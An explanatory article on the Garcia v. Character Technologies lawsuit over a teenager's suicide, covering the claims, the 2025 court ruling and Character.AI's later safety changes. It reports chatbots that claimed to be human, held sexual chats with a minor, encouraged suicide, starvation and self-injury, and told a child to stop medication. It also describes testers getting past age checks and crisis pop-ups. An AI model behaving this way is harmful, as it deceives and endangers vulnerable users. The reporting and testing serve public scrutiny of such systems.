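# Garcia v. Character Technologies: the Character.AI wrongful-death case

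## The app, Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's claims

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a wrongful-death lawsuit in the federal court in Orlando, Florida. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following ten months of conversation with chatbots on the Character.AI app. She sued Character Technologies, the California company behind the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; Google, which had employed both men before they started the company and rehired them in 2024; and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Tech Justice Law, one of the two legal groups that represented the family, describes the lawsuit as the first wrongful-death case against an AI chatbot company on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*. The parties settled before trial, so no court decided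 whether Garcia's allegations were true or whether the app caused her son's death.

The public record of the facts therefore comes mostly from Garcia's side. Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) gives the longest account. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida gives a shorter one, which the judge took from an amended complaint and had to treat as true at that stage.

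### How the app worked

Character.AI offered companion chatbots, which hold ongoing personal conversations with users, often in the role of a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The company called each one a Character. It supplied some itself, and users made others by filling in a form with a name, a picture, a tagline, a short description, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", which usually held sample dialogue. The maker could keep a Character private, share it by link or make it public. Users could also write a "persona" for themselves, which influenced how Characters addressed them. Every Character ran on the company's large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce language.

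It mattered legally who wrote the words because Section 230, a US statute, broadly protects online services from suits over material that other people post. Garcia's lawyers plainly wanted to keep that defence out of the case. Garcia alleged that a Character's maker wrote only the greeting and that the company's model generated everything after it. Her lawyers ran some small tests in June 2024 to support this claim. They made a Character with written instructions never to kiss anyone, but it did so within a few exchanges. They instructed another to refuse requests for stories, but it told one straight away. The tests covered too few Characters to show how often this happened across the app, but the results fit how language models generally behave, since a user's instructions influence the output without fully controlling it.

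Garcia's main complaint about the design was that it made Characters seem human. Three dots appeared while a Character composed a reply, as if someone were typing. Replies included stuttering and filler such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Many Characters insisted they were real people when users asked. An on-screen notice warned that everything Characters say is made up, but Garcia alleged that the type was small and that the Characters contradicted it. In August 2024 her lawyers opened an account as a 13-year-old, and a featured Character called "Mental Health Helper" said it was a real person, not a bot.

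The app was free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription gave users faster replies and early access to new features. The company rated the app for ages 12 and over until July or August 2024, when the rating rose to 17 and over. Garcia dated the change partly from App Store reviews by teenagers angry at losing access. She alleged that the company did nothing to confirm users' ages before the change.

### The founders and Google

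Garcia's case against Google began with events before the app existed. Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue to hold open-ended conversations. According to the court's order, they asked Google to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that people would read too much meaning into text from such models. Garcia alleged that Google still encouraged the two men to stay and keep developing the technology, and that they began work on their startup while Google employed them.

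The founders left Google in November 2021 and put Character.AI on the web in September 2022. In May 2023 the company signed an agreement with Google Cloud for the specialised chips that ran its model, and Google received a convertible note, a loan that can convert into shares. On 2 August 2024, five months after Sewell's death, Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal in which Google took a non-exclusive licence to its language model and rehired both founders along with several key employees. Garcia took these events to mean that a separate company had released a product too risky for Google to release under its own name, and that Google had then obtained the technology.

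Shazeer denied the central parts of that under oath. His August 2025 declaration is among the court papers attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a US Senate subcommittee. He swore that the new model built on research he had published while at Google but contained no Google trade secrets, proprietary code or data. He said that Microsoft and Oracle supplied most of the company's computing power until March 2023, and that Google won the cloud contract against another provider. He also said he did not consider going back to Google until about November 2023. His lawyers added that Google's safety policies had nothing to do with his decision to leave.

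The parents' lawyers answered Shazeer with his own interviews. In one, he had said the idea behind the new company was to "just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". They also filed a declaration from Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until Google fired her in December 2020. The declaration was about a paper in which she and her co-authors had warned of extreme harms from systems that mimic people. This is decent evidence that Shazeer found Google too slow and that the risks were known there, but much weaker evidence of a plan between him and Google. Garcia had alleged "on information and belief" that Google's own technology ended up in the app, meaning that she believed it but could not yet document it, and Shazeer's denial was specific.

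Google said that it neither made nor distributed the app. It also said that Garcia had identified no proprietary Google part in the app, and that as an investor and supplier it had no knowledge of any wrongdoing.

### April 2023 to February 2024

Sewell downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. According to Garcia, he talked mostly to Characters named after figures in the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one called Daenerys Targaryen. She alleged that several Characters had sexual conversations with him even though he had mentioned his age in the chats. By May or June he was spending more time alone in his room, and he quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. By August he was tired and uninterested in class. Late in the year he began paying for the subscription with a cash card meant for school snacks.

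His parents noticed the change but did not know the reason for it. When they took his phone away at night or as a punishment, he looked for an old device or a computer to get back on Character.AI. He was late for school six times because he could not wake up. He saw a therapist five times in November and December 2023. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder, talked to his parents about social media addiction, and recommended that he use less social media, but did not know that he was using Character.AI.

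Garcia's most serious allegation is that after Sewell told the Daenerys Character he was thinking of suicide, it kept returning to the subject, asked whether he had a plan, and responded to his doubts with a message she read as encouragement. The court's summary of the facts omits these messages.

On 23 February 2024 Setzer got into trouble for talking back to a teacher, and his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about "Dany". In an earlier, undated entry, he described being in love with the Character and unable to go a day without her. Garcia learned only later that he had tried to reach the app through her Kindle and work computer. On 28 February (the order misprints the year as 2025) he found the phone and wrote to the Character that he would come home to her. The Character asked him to do so as soon as possible.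 When he asked what would happen if he could come home right now, the Character urged him to. He died that evening.

### What caused the death, on Garcia's account

Garcia claimed that the company designed Characters to seem human and that this design made Sewell dependent on them. She said the dependence deprived him of sleep, school, sport and ordinary company, and that he ended his life in that isolated state. In a March 2025 brief, excerpted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*, her lawyers argued that the issue was the defendants' decision to design a chatbot that they knew, or should have known, would behave this way.

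The chat logs could have settled much of that first step by showing whether a Character claimed to be human, how it answered talk of suicide, and whether the model or Sewell began the sexual exchanges. Timestamps would also show how long he spent on the app and how late at night he used it. But Garcia acknowledged that some of the recovered messages were marked "edited", a label that appeared when a user changed a Character's reply. She could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful, though she expected the company to have them. The parents' lawyers later wrote that Sewell had created Characters that produced sexual messages and messages encouraging suicide, so the defendants would probably have asked how much of the output resulted from what he typed.

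The last exchange also needs interpretation, because "come home" does not mention death. In an earlier conversation, which the court quoted, Sewell told the same Character that he would keep living and try to get back to her, so the idea of returning was not always tied to dying. There was at least one more message from his final minutes, which the parents' lawyers called powerful evidence of causation, but it is blacked out in the public version of their brief. Garcia told the Senate that she had not been allowed to read the message because the company claimed the messages as trade secrets.

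The logs would not have been enough to establish dependence and isolation. They can show hours of use, but whether that use amounted to an addiction is a clinical question, as is whether the app brought on Sewell's depression or an existing depression drew him to the app. The timing favours Garcia, since his decline began within weeks of the download, but it would also fit other explanations. She relied on the therapist's view that some sort of addiction lay behind the decline, but the therapist was thinking of social media and knew nothing of the chatbots. Garcia's material on the adolescent brain was about teenagers in general. A psychiatrist would have had to examine Sewell's own history, and a design expert would have had to explain what a safer version of the app would have done differently and whether he would then have lived. In September 2025 the parents' lawyers were still arguing,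 reasonably, that causation was a question for the fact-finder and that the exchange of evidence was far from complete.

### The claims

The October 2024 complaint had eleven counts and relied mainly on two kinds of claim, negligence and strict product liability. Negligence requires proof that the defendant was careless. Under strict product liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful, but the plaintiff must show that the thing was a product and that it was defective. A design defect is a fault in how a product was planned, such as a missing age check, rather than in the ideas it conveys.

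| Claim | In plain words | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability: failure to warn | The app was dangerous and had no adequate warning | All defendants |
| Strict liability: defective design | The app's plan was unsafe, above all for children | Character Technologies, Google |
| Negligence per se | The company broke laws that protect children from sexual exploitation | Character Technologies |
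| Negligence: failure to warn | The company was careless in not warning users and parents | Character Technologies |
| Negligence: defective design | The company was careless in its design | Character Technologies |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Outrageous conduct caused Garcia severe distress | All defendants |
| Wrongful death | The wrongs above caused Sewell's death | All defendants |
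| Survivor action | Further losses from his injury and death, including lost support and funeral costs | All defendants |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendants kept his fees and personal data without a fair return | All defendants |
| Deceptive and unfair trade practices | Characters passed as real people or licensed therapists | All defendants |
| Loss of consortium | Garcia lost her son's company and affection | All defendants |

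Besides money, Garcia asked for filters on self-harm content, warnings to parents, limits on the use of children's data, and "algorithmic disgorgement", meaning the deletion of models the company had built with improperly obtained data. The May 2025 order does not discuss these remedies.

Garcia amended the complaint twice. The first amendment, which Tech Policy Press dates to 9 November 2024, was partly a response to the judge's request for more information about Google's citizenship. The judge wanted to confirm that the two sides came from different states, which was the basis for the case being in federal court, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son’s Suicide* (2024). By the time of the ruling, Garcia was also arguing that Google was liable as a component part manufacturer (a company that supplies part of a finished product) and for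 aiding and abetting Character Technologies. Neither theory appears among the original eleven counts. The second amendment, on 1 July 2025, added Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., as a plaintiff and dropped Alphabet, as well as the claims that the court had dismissed or the parties had agreed to withdraw. It also gave more detail on Google's alleged help and the app's technical design, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

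In January 2025 the defendants moved to dismiss the first amended complaint. A motion to dismiss asks the judge to end a case before the two sides have gathered and tested the evidence. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in her favour, and decides whether they support a plausible legal claim. The judge does not have to accept legal conclusions, even if the complaint presents them as facts. Disputing what had happened to Sewell would therefore not have helped the defendants at this stage. They argued that the Characters' output was protected speech, that the app was a service and not a product, and that they had owed him no legal duty. In May 2025 the judge dismissed the emotional distress claim and let the others go forward.

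## The May 2025 ruling on speech, product defects and Google's role

Judge Anne C. Conway heard argument on the motions to dismiss on 28 April 2025. She signed a 49-page order on 20 May, and the court filed it the next day. It was the first ruling of its kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all of Garcia's claims and that the app was not a product. Conway accepted neither argument, but she left the First Amendment question more open than many people on both sides later suggested.

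### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies argued in its motion, quoted by Law360, that the lawsuit would violate the rights of "millions" of users to engage in and receive protected speech. The company was relying on its users' rights more than its own. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on his blog, law professor Eric Goldman suggested that it did so to avoid saying whether it was the publisher of what its Characters wrote, which it might want to deny in a defamation case. He thought this choice gave up some of the company's best arguments. He was also uneasy about a listener's right to receive speech when the listener was a boy allegedly addicted to it.

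Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights. Litigants can usually assert someone else's rights only if they have a close relationship with that person and something hinders the person from protecting their own interests. Courts relax this rule for sellers, and Conway cited a case in which the Supreme Court let a beer vendor assert the rights of the young men she could not sell to. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida held that Character Technologies could likewise assert its users' rights.

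Character Technologies still had to show that what its users received was speech. It compared Characters to the computer-controlled figures in video games and to people talking on social media. Conway wrote that the argument depended on *how* the chatbot resembled these things. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot, music and the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court reasoned that a platform that compiles other people's posts into a feed is expressing something itself. Conway found that the defendants had not explained which of these reasons also applied to words an LLM strings together.

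Garcia wanted the court to ask whether anyone intended to convey a message. Conway agreed with the defendants that this test applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, not words. But because the test is meant to determine whether conduct is enough like speech, she inferred that speech must itself be expressive.

In considering whether the Characters' output was expressive, Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, which compared two ways of moderating a social media site. If the owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position, the algorithm carries out their choice to exclude a message. If they ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what that means, it is less clear that a human being has made an expressive choice. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the second case, and wrote that she was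 "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

Conway decided only that the defendants had not shown enough to end the case before anyone had gathered evidence. She did not decide whether the output is protected speech. The defendants could have tried again at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything for a trial. Garcia's lawyers overstated the result in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), writing that the outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention.

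### The objections and the refused appeal

Most of the published criticism was about Conway's use of Barrett's opinion. Clay Calvert's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (AEI, 2025) points out that it did not fit the rest of her reasoning. She had just let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but Barrett was asking whether a platform's owners make editorial choices about other people's posts. A right to receive speech may not depend on the sender having any rights. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) cites a 1965 case about foreign propaganda, in which one justice thought Americans could have a right to receive it whether or not the foreign government had a right to send it. I think this is the hardest criticism to answer, but it doesn't settle the matter, because propaganda has human authors and a chatbot's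 text may have none.

In *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, law professor Jane Bambauer objected to Barrett's reasoning itself. She argued that a superhero film is still speech even if the studio chose every detail to give audiences what they want. She also noted that Conway, a few pages later, called the chatbot's output "expressions".

Other critics argued that human choices do shape the output. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2025), a free-speech non-profit, compared developers, who select training material and then fine-tune the model, to parade organisers, whose choice of marchers the Supreme Court has treated as expression. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation cited ELIZA, an early chatbot whose programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for its replies. ELIZA asked about other relatives if a user mentioned "my mother", but about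 the father himself if a user mentioned "my father". Weizenbaum could not predict everything ELIZA would print, because it often repeated the user's words. The two groups argued that modern developers similarly express themselves through training data, the grading of draft answers and standing instructions, and that users do so through their prompts.

This argument is convincing about a chatbot's general manner and the subjects it avoids, but less so about any single reply, which no developer chose or saw. It also creates a difficulty for both sides. The company wanted the replies to count as speech without having to say it was the speaker. Garcia needed the company to have enough control over the replies to be responsible for them, but not so much that they became its speech. Yet her own complaint, which FIRE quoted, described the output as what the defendants "said to Sewell" through their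 product.

FIRE also argued that if LLM output were not speech, a government could forbid AI systems to criticise officials, and nobody could sue over a defamatory chatbot, because defamation requires a false statement. These are good reasons for a court to avoid such a ruling, but Conway had not made one.

The critics are probably right that a chatbot's conversation is speech in the ordinary legal sense, but it is less clear how much that would have helped the defendants. FIRE thought it might end the lawsuit, because courts have refused for decades to hold broadcasters, publishers and game makers liable for how audiences react to ideas. In 1979, for example, a federal court in Florida rejected a claim that television violence had "addicted" a boy and led him to commit violence. The Center for Democracy & Technology and Electronic Frontier Foundation were more cautious, writing that protection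 for chatbot output would not rule out liability in every case. Garcia put the point more bluntly to the Senate, saying that an adult who sent a child the same sexual messages would be in prison.

Character Technologies and Google asked for an interlocutory appeal, which is an appeal on a single legal question before the trial court has finished the case. Defendants have no automatic right to one when a judge refuses to dismiss a lawsuit. FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, explains that the judge can allow one if the question is controlling and debatable and an answer might significantly speed up the case. Four sets of outside groups asked to file briefs on whether Conway should allow the appeal, but she turned all four away as unhelpful, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025).

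Conway then refused to allow an immediate appeal in July. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she reasoned that the case would go forward even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations. FIRE had called the speech issue a question of pure law. Conway's answer seems reasonable to me, because a ruling that the output was speech would still have left a dispute over matters such as age checks. Because she refused, no higher court considered whether the output was speech before the parties settled.

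### The line between design and content

Conway's ruling on product liability avoided much of the speech problem. Florida took its strict product liability rule from a legal treatise whose examples of products are physical things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words or images as products, and they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. Conway drew on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the ride-hailing app had distracted him. The trial court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not any idea in it.

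She ruled that Character.AI was likewise a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The table sorts the allegations she listed. The last column, which is not from her ruling, shows whether a repair would change the text users read.

| Allegation | Conway's category | Would a repair change the text? |
|---|---|---|
| No check of users' ages | Design | Not by itself |
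| No tool for reporting problems | Design | No |
| No way for users to exclude indecent content | Design | Yes |
| Human mannerisms | Design | Mostly yes |
| Sexual conversations | Content | Yes |
| Remarks about suicide | Content | Yes |

The mannerisms are hard to separate from speech. Conway cited the complaint's paragraph about stuttering and sounds such as "Uhm", which are text produced by the same model as everything else a Character writes. The three dots that imitate typing would have been a clearer example of a design feature. Eric Goldman's blog calls the whole distinction between design and speech "illusory", since nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does, and since design is itself a form of expression. FIRE quoted an Illinois judge who had rejected a similar argument about video games, reasoning that a ban on ending chapters with cliffhangers would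 restrict authors even if it left every sentence alone. Bambauer, however, thought Conway's distinction was correct.

I think the line holds for some of the mannerisms. A company can give all its Characters a hesitant, human way of talking whatever the subject, and it could remove that habit without banning any idea. The line fails when a Character insists that it is a real person, because that is a statement with a meaning. Garcia had a better claim for this under Florida's deceptive trade practices law, which usually deals with false statements. Conway let that claim proceed on the allegation that Sewell believed the Characters were real, but noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist Characters were licensed.

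Causation is a second difficulty. Conway accepted that Sewell's harm may have come from the conversations themselves, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible. That reasoning was enough for a motion to dismiss, but it would have needed more support at trial, even for the age check, which looks like the clearest design defect. Sewell was 14 and the app was rated 12 and over, so a perfect age check would still have let him in. It would have protected him only if the company had also barred teenagers or given them a more restricted version, and an argument for restricting what Characters may say to teenagers is again about content.

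### The two theories against Google

Google had said that it neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia therefore needed a legal theory for holding Google liable for another company's product, and Conway allowed two such theories.

Under the first, Google was a component part manufacturer. Florida law makes the supplier of a part liable in either of two situations:

- The part was itself defective and caused the harm.
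- The supplier substantially participated in building the part into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips. She said the defect was the model's human-like manner, which led Sewell to read too much into its words. Conway found these allegations sufficient, but added that Google would not have supplied a part if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. Three months later, Shazeer gave a sworn account of the model that was very close to that scenario. If his account had held up in discovery, the theory that Google supplied a part would have been hard to sustain.

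Goldman worried that the ruling suggested any company that lets others build on its language model could be strictly liable for what they make.

The second theory was aiding and abetting, which requires that someone else committed a wrong, that the defendant actually knew of it, and that the defendant gave substantial help. A plaintiff can prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence, but showing that the defendant should have known is not enough. Garcia relied on Google's internal research into the dangers of LaMDA, the earlier model that she said the app was based on. Conway thought this could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. That is a large inference, since the research was about an earlier model. Goldman pointed out that Google may have believed later changes had dealt with the concerns.

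Garcia's claim that Google substantially helped Character Technologies faced a difficulty in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for a terrorist attack because they had offered the attackers only what they offered everyone. Conway said Google's cloud services were different because they were available only to highly sophisticated customers and Google had fitted them to Character Technologies' needs. In one of the briefs that Conway declined to consider, the technology trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025) argued that Character Technologies had only chosen and configured tools from Google's public range, as any business customer does. They wrote that if such services counted as substantial help, firms that process payments or deliver web pages could face similar suits.

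Their description of cloud computing is accurate, and Shazeer testified under oath that Character Technologies had earlier relied on Microsoft and Oracle, which suggests Google was replaceable. But Garcia had alleged more than a cloud contract. Google's investment in the company and their 2024 deal made the relationship closer than an ordinary sale, although they are weak evidence of what Google knew while Sewell was using the app.

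### The duty of care, the dismissed claim and the founders

The negligence claims required a legal duty. In Florida, a defendant usually has no duty to prevent a suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that nobody had physical custody of Sewell. Conway found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and could control that risk.

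The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed because such claims typically require offensive physical contact, and all of Sewell's exchanges took place on a screen. Conway added that any outrageous conduct was aimed at Sewell, not at his mother, who was not present for it. She did not give Garcia permission to amend the claim.

Shazeer and De Freitas also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Garcia conceded that the ordinary grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, but argued that the company was the founders' "alter ego". That theory required her to show that they dominated it so completely that it had no separate existence, that they used it for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the harm. Conway thought the allegations could conceivably support the theory. She denied the founders' motions, gave Garcia 90 days to gather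 evidence, and let the founders file again afterwards. The Tech Justice Law Project was wrong to announce that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction, because Conway had not yet decided that question.

Shazeer renewed his challenge on 19 August 2025, after handing over about 430 documents. In the papers attached to Garcia's testimony, Shazeer said that the company had its own board, accounts and outside investors, and that he had been a minority shareholder since its March 2023 funding round. The parents' lawyers called him the majority shareholder and sole director. The two sides also disagreed about whether the alter-ego rule can apply when both the company and its founder are from outside Florida. Capriel (2025), in *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues*, reported that in December 2025 Garcia was still fighting a co-founder's attempt to leave the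 case. Law360's dated list of its coverage, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, includes no ruling on the renewed challenge before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

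## Character.AI's safety changes and how far they went

Character Technologies changed its app repeatedly while Garcia's lawsuit was under way. It announced a crisis pop-up on the day she sued, and thirteen months later it barred users under 18 from open-ended chat with its Characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains the most detailed public list of the changes. Attorney General Russell Coleman sued the company over child safety in January 2026, and his office went through the company's blog posts to argue that the measures had fallen short.

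### Warnings and filters, October 2024 to March 2025

The pop-up, announced on 22 October 2024, directed users to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline if they typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. It was a response to the kind of conversation Garcia had described, and some of what she alleged about her son's earlier chats would probably have triggered it. The last exchange probably would not have, because the messages made public from it are about coming home.

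The same post listed less suggestive material for minors, a revised reminder that Characters are not people, and a notice after an hour's use. In its complaint, Kentucky treats these changes as already in place, but at least the reminder and the notice were not. The company later promised a separate model for under-18s, but the technology news site Futurism pointed out that it gave no firm date for the model, the reminder, or the notice. In December the company was still "in the process" of adding the reminder and the notice, according to The Verge's article *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*.

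Futurism's reporters tested the app soon after Garcia sued. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) recalled finding many Characters devoted to suicide. Their profiles often advertised skill in preventing it, but they drew users into role-play that romanticised it, and one discouraged the reporters from contacting a real hotline. In another Futurism test, which Kentucky's lawyers cited, a reporter who gave their age as 16 talked to a Character that promoted anorexia. A warning appeared only after the harmful advice, and the conversation continued. The reporters were looking for bad examples, so their tests can't establish how often an ordinary teenager would have met one, but they found serious gaps in both the pop-up and the filters.

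The separate model for teenagers, released in December 2024, was the company's main answer to the claim that Characters had sexual conversations with a boy who had mentioned his age. The company's guidelines, quoted by the policy tracker ConductAtlas, describe stricter classifiers (programs that screen text for sensitive content) and a narrower set of Characters. Staff were supposed to have reviewed every Character that teenagers could still reach. Characters presented as psychologists or doctors stayed on the app, with a stronger warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

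Teenagers also lost the ability to edit a Character's replies, which had let users add material that the filters would otherwise block. This may have mattered in Sewell's case, given the edited messages on his account. But all these limits depended on the birth date a user typed in, which the company did not check until late 2025, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be an adult could avoid them.

On 25 March 2025, Character.AI introduced Parental Insights, a weekly summary for parents of their child's average daily time on the app, the Characters the child used most, and the time spent with each. Sewell's parents had seen him withdraw without knowing why, and such a summary might have pointed them to the app. It left out the content of the chats, so it would not have shown them that he was talking about suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General cited a press report from that week that a child could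 stop the summaries by changing the email address on the account. A child could also avoid them by opening a new account with a false age.

### Tests of the teenage version

Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, assessed the app in April 2025 and advises against anyone under 18 using it. Its testers encountered harms throughout their testing and could repeatedly get the app to give advice that would be dangerous to follow. Kentucky's lawyers also quoted its finding that the safeguards were especially weak in voice mode, where teenagers could easily reach sexual role-play. Because the testers were trying to elicit harmful answers, their work is better evidence that the safeguards could fail than of how often they did.

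Two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, tested the app. ParentsTogether's researchers spent six weeks on it and logged 50 hours of conversation, according to CBS News. ParentsTogether Action (2025) reported 98 instances of violence or of harm to the user or others, and 58 of risks to mental health, including one in which a Character told a user posing as a child to stop taking prescribed medication. These two categories alone averaged about three instances an hour.

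These testers were also looking for harmful responses, which probably raised the count. But they used accounts registered to minors, months after Character.AI released its model for teenagers, so false birth dates can't explain the results. Their test is the best public evidence that the filters worked badly even for children who gave their real age.

Character.AI staff reviewed the findings and tried to reproduce them, according to Mashable's *Character.AI* (2025). They concluded that some but not all of the conversations broke the company's rules, and they adjusted some classifiers.

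Stating one's age in a chat did not reliably help either. According to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported in October 2025 that a Character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with an adult reporter after she said she was a child. The company later removed the Character.

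### The end of open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, teenagers could chat for up to two hours a day, and that limit would shrink over the following weeks. About 10% of the app's 20 million users would lose access, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The earlier measures had tried to make the conversations safer or shorter. Under the new rule, a 14-year-old who gave his true age could not have had a conversation like Sewell's with the Daenerys Character.

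To enforce the rule, the company introduced age assurance, estimating or verifying users' ages instead of relying on the ages they gave. The Verge's *Character ai under 18 chat ban* describes an in-house model that classified users based on the types of Characters they chose and other data from the app and third parties. Users who disputed the result could prove their age through an outside firm, Persona, which kept identity documents for a week, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

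PiunikaWeb reported that on the day of the deadline this system was running only in the United States and had wrongly classed some adults as minors. Elsewhere, the ban seems to have depended at first on the age users gave. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the ban as in force since 25 November. But Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warned in an undated guide from around the changeover that the app did not verify ages and that users could easily enter a false one.

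The false birth date still worked in the United States too. In early December 2025 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* found it easy to reach the adult version by lying about age. The journalists then told a Character that they wanted to die. A link to mental health resources appeared, but they could close it and keep chatting for as long as they liked, while still expressing distress. This brief, informal test doesn't show whether the age model would have caught the account later, since a model that relies on a person's activity has little data at first. A child could exploit the same delay by opening another account.

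Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with a structured format called Stories. Feedbagel's *Character.AI launches structured Stories feature for teens, restricts open-ended chats* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure book. Stories removed much of the open-ended conversation that Garcia blamed for her son's attachment, but teenagers could still spend time with the same Characters. They also kept their old chat histories and could turn them into short audio and video stories. Karandeep Anand, the company's chief executive, told Mashable that sexual or violent material in those histories would not carry over. Kentucky alleged that Stories showed explicit relationships and violence, but gave no example with the claim.

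The company also promised to set up and fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit that would research "novel safety techniques", especially for AI entertainment. This promise did not by itself fix any of the defects Garcia alleged.

### Why the company ended the chats

Character.AI's announcement mentioned news reports and regulators' questions about what teenagers might read in a chat and how open-ended chat might affect them "even when content controls work perfectly". Anand, speaking to Mashable, denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the ban and called it "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown. He also referred to OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable.

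The timing suggests outside pressure. Several more families had sued six weeks earlier, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was questioning seven companies about chatbots and children. The day before the announcement, two senators had proposed banning companion chatbots for minors. The worry about long-term effects was older. Garcia had alleged a year earlier that the app made her son dependent on it, and the company had responded with filters and a reminder after an hour of use.

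Anand's explanation better accounts for the kind of change the company made. If the only problem had been what Characters wrote, better filters would have been the obvious response. The company instead removed the conversations altogether, acting on the possibility that they could harm a teenager whatever they contained. That is close to Garcia's theory, although taking a precaution is not an admission that she was right. Regulators were asking about the same possibility, so both explanations can be true.

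Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for several of the families, praised the decision in Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), saying that in 30 years of litigation he had never before seen a company "take responsibility in this manner". He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, the trade group that had sided with Google over cloud services, compared the ban to the age ratings that film and game companies adopt voluntarily.

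Garcia called the plan for checking ages "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work. Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, another of the families' lawyers, welcomed the changes as a "good first step" but warned that suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become attached to Characters might hurt them. The shrinking daily limit reduced that risk only slightly. She also objected that adults could become dependent in the same way, and that the company had not changed the design for them. Her second objection seems stronger, because the ban did not change how human the Characters seemed.

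Bergman's phrase about taking responsibility is generous in one respect, because the company statements that Kentucky and the press quoted describe new features and a general commitment to safety without explaining what went wrong in Sewell's conversations or why the earlier safeguards failed. In its October announcement, the company apologized to the teenagers who were about to lose their chats.

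### Kentucky's evidence

On 8 January 2026, Coleman sued Character Technologies, Shazeer and De Freitas, but not Google. He alleged that minors could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date or using other well-known workarounds, and that the company could withdraw its voluntary measures at any time. He made the allegation about workarounds "upon information and belief", though his lawyers could also cite the *60 Minutes* test.

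Character.AI replied that it was reviewing the allegations and had been talking to the Kentucky attorney general's office for months. In Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), a spokesperson said the company had gone "much further than the law requires" by ending open-ended chat for under-18s "in the U.S."

Much of the complaint's evidence was blacked out until Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. The new text included chats that he dated to 2025, which Horwitz (2026) described for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. In one, a user was unhappy about their appearance, and a Character insulted them and recommended starvation. In another, a Character encouraged someone who was thinking about self-injury. The filing also quoted a March 2025 email to the company's help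 centre, in which a user reported that a Character had mocked them as mentally ill and urged them to kill themselves. The help centre sent an automated reply promising to look into it.

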